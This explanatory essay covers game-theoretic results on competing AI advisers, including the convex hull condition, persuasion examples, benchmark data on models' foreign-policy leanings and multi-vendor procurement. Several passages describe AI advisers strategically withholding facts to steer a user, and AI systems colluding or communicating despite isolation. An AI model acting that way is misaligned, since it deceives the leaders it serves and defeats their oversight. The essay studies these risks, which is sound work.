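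Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation alerts the leader to a plan's harmful consequences, which matters most to leaders who will be held accountable for mistakes. But the leader has to know which way the adviser leans. In one example, a hawkish adviser's recommendation of an operation raises its estimated chance of success to 84 per cent, but a president who thought the adviser was neutral would estimate 92 per cent.

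These advisers follow fixed habits, but a calculating adviser can change what he says when the leader also consults someone else. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a politically close adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may do best to drop the friendly one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser.

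### One persuader and two

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced a model they called Bayesian persuasion. In this model, an adviser commits to a rule for what he will reveal, then learns the facts and follows the rule. The person he advises knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from what she hears.

Even so, a lone adviser can make his information worthless to the decision-maker. Suppose 30 per cent of the proposals a leader receives are good. His department knows which ones and wants him to approve as many as possible, so it recommends every good proposal and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Half of the recommended proposals are then good, which is just enough for the leader to approve them. He approves 60 per cent of all proposals and is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if he had refused every proposal without reading it.

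This is a small case of a result in Yachbes and Tardos's *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026). They study an AI system that has the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions and whose objective is to get the user to answer yes to as many as possible. The user gains nothing from the system's best strategy when the questions are unrelated. She may gain if they are related, but her score is at most one and a half times what she would get alone.

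Gentzkow and Kamenica later studied several persuaders and, according to Yachbes and Tardos's summary, identified conditions under which competing persuaders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any fact to what the others disclose. Competition can then bring out a fact that colluders might agree to withhold, because any persuader who would gain from disclosing it is free to do so.

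*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a courtroom example to show what competition adds. The accused is guilty with probability two-thirds, and only the lawyers know whether the accused is guilty. The table shows how much each person values each verdict.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty person convicted | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilty person acquitted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
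| Innocent person convicted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent person acquitted | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose neither lawyer realises that the judge will hear the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer declares every innocent client innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. This declaration leaves the judge evenly balanced, and in the example she then acquits. Her average score is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without a hearing. She would score 2 if she knew the truth.

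Now suppose the prosecutor knows what the defence lawyer is doing. The prosecutor's average score is 2/3 if he stays silent and 4/3 if he always reveals the truth, so he reveals it, and the defence lawyer cannot undo this. The judge's score in every row is the sum of the two lawyers' scores. Whenever she does worse than she would with the truth, at least one lawyer also does worse and has a reason to reveal it.

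### The convex hull condition

Collina and colleagues extend this reasoning to a user, Alice, who has any number of AI advisers. Alice must choose an action a, whose value to her depends on a state of the world y that she cannot observe. She has some relevant information and the advisers have more. Each adviser, or the company behind it, has its own view of how good each action would be in each state.

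The companies move first, each committing to a conversation rule that fixes how its system will reply at every point in any conversation. Collina and colleagues compare this to training a model, fixing its weights and releasing it. Alice learns the rules, decides how to question each system, talks to them all privately and then acts. The companies choose their rules knowing she will do this. In equilibrium, no company could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs.

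The theorems require Alice's preferences to be close to a weighted mixture of the advisers' preferences:

|w₁U₁(a,y) + w₂U₂(a,y) + … + wₖUₖ(a,y) + c − u(a,y)| ≤ ε, for every a and y

Here u(a,y) is the value of the action to Alice, and U₁ to Uₖ are its values to the k advisers. The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The constant c can be any number, since adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's choice. The error ε is the largest gap between the mixture and Alice's preferences. The possible mixtures form the convex hull of the advisers' preferences, which is why this is called the convex hull condition.

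Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model's objective includes patients' recovery but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so no single model's objective matches the doctor's. If every relevant company has a model, however, the biases cancel out when the objectives are averaged, leaving only patients' recovery.

The three main theorems all assume this condition, but they differ in what they ask of Alice.

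| What Alice does | What else has to be true | Her result in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the advisers in the best possible way and takes the best action | A perfectly aligned adviser could teach her which action is best | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her |
| Honestly reports what she expects from each action in every round, then usually picks the best | Her information and the advisers' are partial substitutes for each other | Close to the best possible, with losses from ε, poor estimates and imperfect choices |
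| Tests every adviser beforehand and uses only the best one | Nothing more | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her |

The proof of the first theorem resembles the courtroom example. If any one company adopted the rule of a perfectly aligned adviser, Alice would learn her best action. In equilibrium, no company would gain by switching to that rule. Adding up the companies' results with the weights w shows that Alice would not gain much either, so she must already be doing nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

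The second theorem is more realistic about people, because Alice does not have to plan her questions or always choose correctly, but its guarantee holds only for extremely long conversations. For a choice between two actions valued from 0 to 1, the formulas require about 60 trillion rounds to ensure, with 90 per cent probability, that her estimates are within 0.1. This is a worst-case bound and real conversations could do much better, but the theorem guarantees nothing about an exchange of ordinary length.

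The third theorem is closest to how an organisation buys software. An adviser that Alice does not select still has a stake in what she does, so it would rather be selected for offering a more helpful rule than end up worse off because a rival steered her.

### Why opposition matters more than number

Troop numbers make the condition easier to picture. Suppose a leader ideally wants 30,000 troops, and his loss from sending x thousand is (x − 30)². One adviser wants none and another wants 60,000, with losses of the same form. Mixing the advisers' losses half and half gives

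½x² + ½(x − 60)² = (x − 30)² + 900

This equals the leader's own loss plus a constant, so the condition holds exactly, with ε = 0, even though each adviser's preferred number of troops differs from the leader's by 30,000.

Now suppose the advisers want 50,000 and 60,000. Any mixture of their losses is lowest between those two figures, so no mixture matches a leader who wants 30,000. If he can choose anything from 0 to 60,000, the closest mixture has an ε of 1,200, and the theorems guarantee only that his loss is at most 2,400. Even his worst possible choice gives a loss of only 900, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Adding fifty more advisers who want figures between 50,000 and 60,000 would not change this, but adding one who wants 10,000 would restore the exact match, because 30,000 is halfway between 10,000 and 50,000.

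The advisers also have to surround the leader on every issue at once. If a hawk and a dove both want a larger defence budget than he does, no mixture of their views matches his. Surrounding him on several independent issues generally takes at least one more adviser than there are issues.

Opposed advisers can still be useless if their preferences don't depend on the facts. Suppose the right number is either 10,000 or 50,000, with equal probability, and only the advisers know which. Without help the leader sends 30,000. One adviser wants 0 and the other wants 60,000, whatever the facts are. If an adviser's loss is the squared distance, in thousands, from the number he wants, each loses 900 when the leader sends 30,000, but an average of 1,300 when the leader learns the truth and acts on it. Both therefore keep quiet, and the leader learns nothing. The convex hull condition rules this case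 out because the same weights have to work in every state of the world.

The condition holds if one adviser instead wants 30,000 more than the facts justify and the other wants 30,000 fewer. Each then loses 1,300 on average from silence and 900 from the truth. Either adviser would tell the truth even without a rival, whereas truthfulness in the courtroom example depends on the rivalry. A leader should therefore look for advisers who lean in opposite directions but would all change their recommendation if the facts changed.

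Advisers in this theory compete through what they reveal. They cannot make offers or change Alice's list of options. The theorems therefore do not protect against an adviser who offers a leader only 60,000 troops or none, because a leader who learns that 30,000 would be best still cannot choose that number.

### Tests of the theory

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model. For ethical judgements, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the human, with instructions to score actions in 1,000 scenarios from 0 to 100 by common sense and gut feeling. A related model reworded those instructions in 100 ways, and the researchers treated each version as an imperfectly aligned adviser. For films, they compared people's average ratings with those of 100 AI "viewers" made in the same way. They fitted the mixture's weights on part of the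 data and measured the error on the rest.

With all 100 advisers, the best mixture's squared error was about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser's on ethics, and about 71 per cent lower on films. Simple averaging worked badly, and did worse than the best single adviser on films. Results were similar when the advisers had clearly different outlooks, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or an action fan and a romance fan.

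In the opinion-poll test, which used real disagreement, Collina and colleagues compared randomly chosen Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as race, gender and climate with the opinions of nine language models. Mixtures of the models' opinions again came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they test a weaker version of it. The theorems require the mixture to be close for every action in every state, whereas the tests measured average error. A mixture also has a built-in advantage over the best single adviser, which is itself one of the possible mixtures. In the tests on ethics, the "human" and all the advisers were the same model given different instructions. The poor performance of simple averaging does not count against the theory, which requires only that the right weights exist,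 not that Alice find them.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small versions of the game in which Alice selects one adviser from up to six. Even in the worst equilibrium for her, Alice always did at least as well as the theory's guaranteed minimum, and usually better. In most of the games, adding a second adviser significantly improved her outcome. However, the advisers were tables of numbers, so the simulations do not show how language models or the companies that make them would behave.

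### Do the models' preferences surround the leader's?

Some evidence comes from a foreign-policy benchmark by CSIS and Scale AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven language models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with different countries swapped in to make 66,473 questions. The questions have no right answers because they were meant to show which way each model leans.

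The models differed most on escalation. In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 45 per cent when the only options were to use force or not. A leader who would use force in 30 per cent of such cases falls between them. He could not rely on developers' names to find opposed advisers, because models from the same developer can also differ. When there was a third option, Llama 3.1 8B chose force much more often than the larger model in its family.

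The models were much more alike on cooperation. Each recommended the cooperative course more than 75 per cent of the time to each of five major powers, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. A president considering leaving a treaty might find that all his AI advisers tended to advise against it. All the models were also more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, according to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*. Because they all have this bias, giving some models more weight than others would not remove it.

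Even the gap on escalation is only suggestive, because the condition has to hold in each crisis, and two models could each choose force 30 per cent of the time but in entirely different crises. The seven models also date from 2024, so a government would have to repeat the test on the models it plans to use. It could also include the leader's own answers in that test and check whether any mixture of the models reproduces them.

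The condition could also arise by chance. If every company tries to match its model to the user's aims and errs in a random direction, the errors cancel out in a large enough group of models. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models would be enough. With three actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 355 models. No leader will consult that many, and the formula assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful because accurate models tend to share errors.

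A leader's office could deliberately create opposition by giving models different goals, much as Eisenhower gave his Solarium teams different strategies. Jensen and colleagues think training and instruction can shape models' preferences. But the utilitarian and the legal analyst in Collina and colleagues' work only scored scenarios, which does not establish that a model would choose what to reveal in order to advance an assigned goal.

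### Would the advisers compete?

The theorems assume that each company chooses its own rule, which could fail to hold if the systems coordinated. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and later work that people can prevent collusion even among very capable systems. To collude, systems need a common aim, some way to coordinate, and confidence that none of them will defect. Operators can make these conditions hard to meet by using systems with different designs, training and knowledge, restricting communication, keeping systems from remembering earlier tasks, and rewarding any system that exposes another's deception.

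Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and would then act as a single agent however much people tried to set them against each other. If he is right, restricting messages between the systems is not enough. But his argument concerns systems far more capable than an adviser needs to be, and a government could start using Drexler's precautions now.

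The precautions also have to work in practice. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

The convex hull condition gives some protection against collusion. When the match is exact, any outcome that is worse for the leader than what a perfectly aligned adviser would achieve is also worse for at least one of the advisers. That adviser would join a deal only if he got something else in return. For example, a hawk who cares most about troops and a dove who cares most about a treaty could each keep quiet on the question that matters most to the other. Both might gain while the leader made two bad decisions. His staff should therefore look for patterns across decisions, because a single decision might not reveal such a trade.

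Too much isolation can also make the advice useless. The two lawyers in the courtroom example did not collude, but the judge learned nothing useful because neither lawyer took account of the other. To avoid this, a government could tell the companies that rivals will advise on the same questions, while still keeping the systems apart as they work.

Companies that know about their rivals may still fail to find the equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Safwan Hossain and colleagues that even one persuader's best response to the others is, in general, very hard to compute. Companies might instead adjust by trial and error. In simulations by Collina and colleagues, advisers who took turns improving their rules did reach equilibria, but the games were tiny.

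### Can a leader respond as the theorems require?

The first theorem assumes that the leader understands each system's conversation rule, plans the best questions, weighs every answer correctly and chooses the best action. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a leader who could do all this would be unlikely to be one whose own inquiries usually fail. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had a much easier task and still often deferred to advisers who were wrong.

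Testing advisers beforehand and then using only one would suit a busy leader better, because his office could do most of the work before any crisis. It could run each system on past decisions and measure how well the results would have served him. But someone would have to define what serving him well means, and that person would gain much of the influence the leader was trying to keep. The guarantee also covers only the average over many cases. If the adviser was wrong about a particular decision, the leader would have no second adviser to point out the mistake.

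Both approaches depend on the companies sticking to their rules. If a company can change its system after the test, the leader no longer knows what he is consulting. Collina and colleagues think commitment reasonably describes today's models, whose weights stay fixed after expensive training, but they expect it to fit less well as AI agents start to change over time.

### Several suppliers

American policy already favours having more than one supplier. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, Donald Trump criticised earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*,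 Nguyen sees using several rival suppliers as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point.

That is a good reason to have several suppliers, and having them makes it easier for a leader to refuse one system's advice and turn to another. But the systems may not give him opposing advice, because the companies are competing for the same customer and all have a reason to build what the same officials ask for. The memorandum also calls for systems that users can steer towards a given set of objectives. If one office writes those objectives for every system, three suppliers could end up in the same position as the advisers at 50,000 and 60,000 troops.

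The memorandum would help with commitment, because it seeks to stop companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A leader could then be more confident that the adviser he tested is the one he is using. The officials who approve the changes could still alter every system at once, so he would need to know about those changes too.
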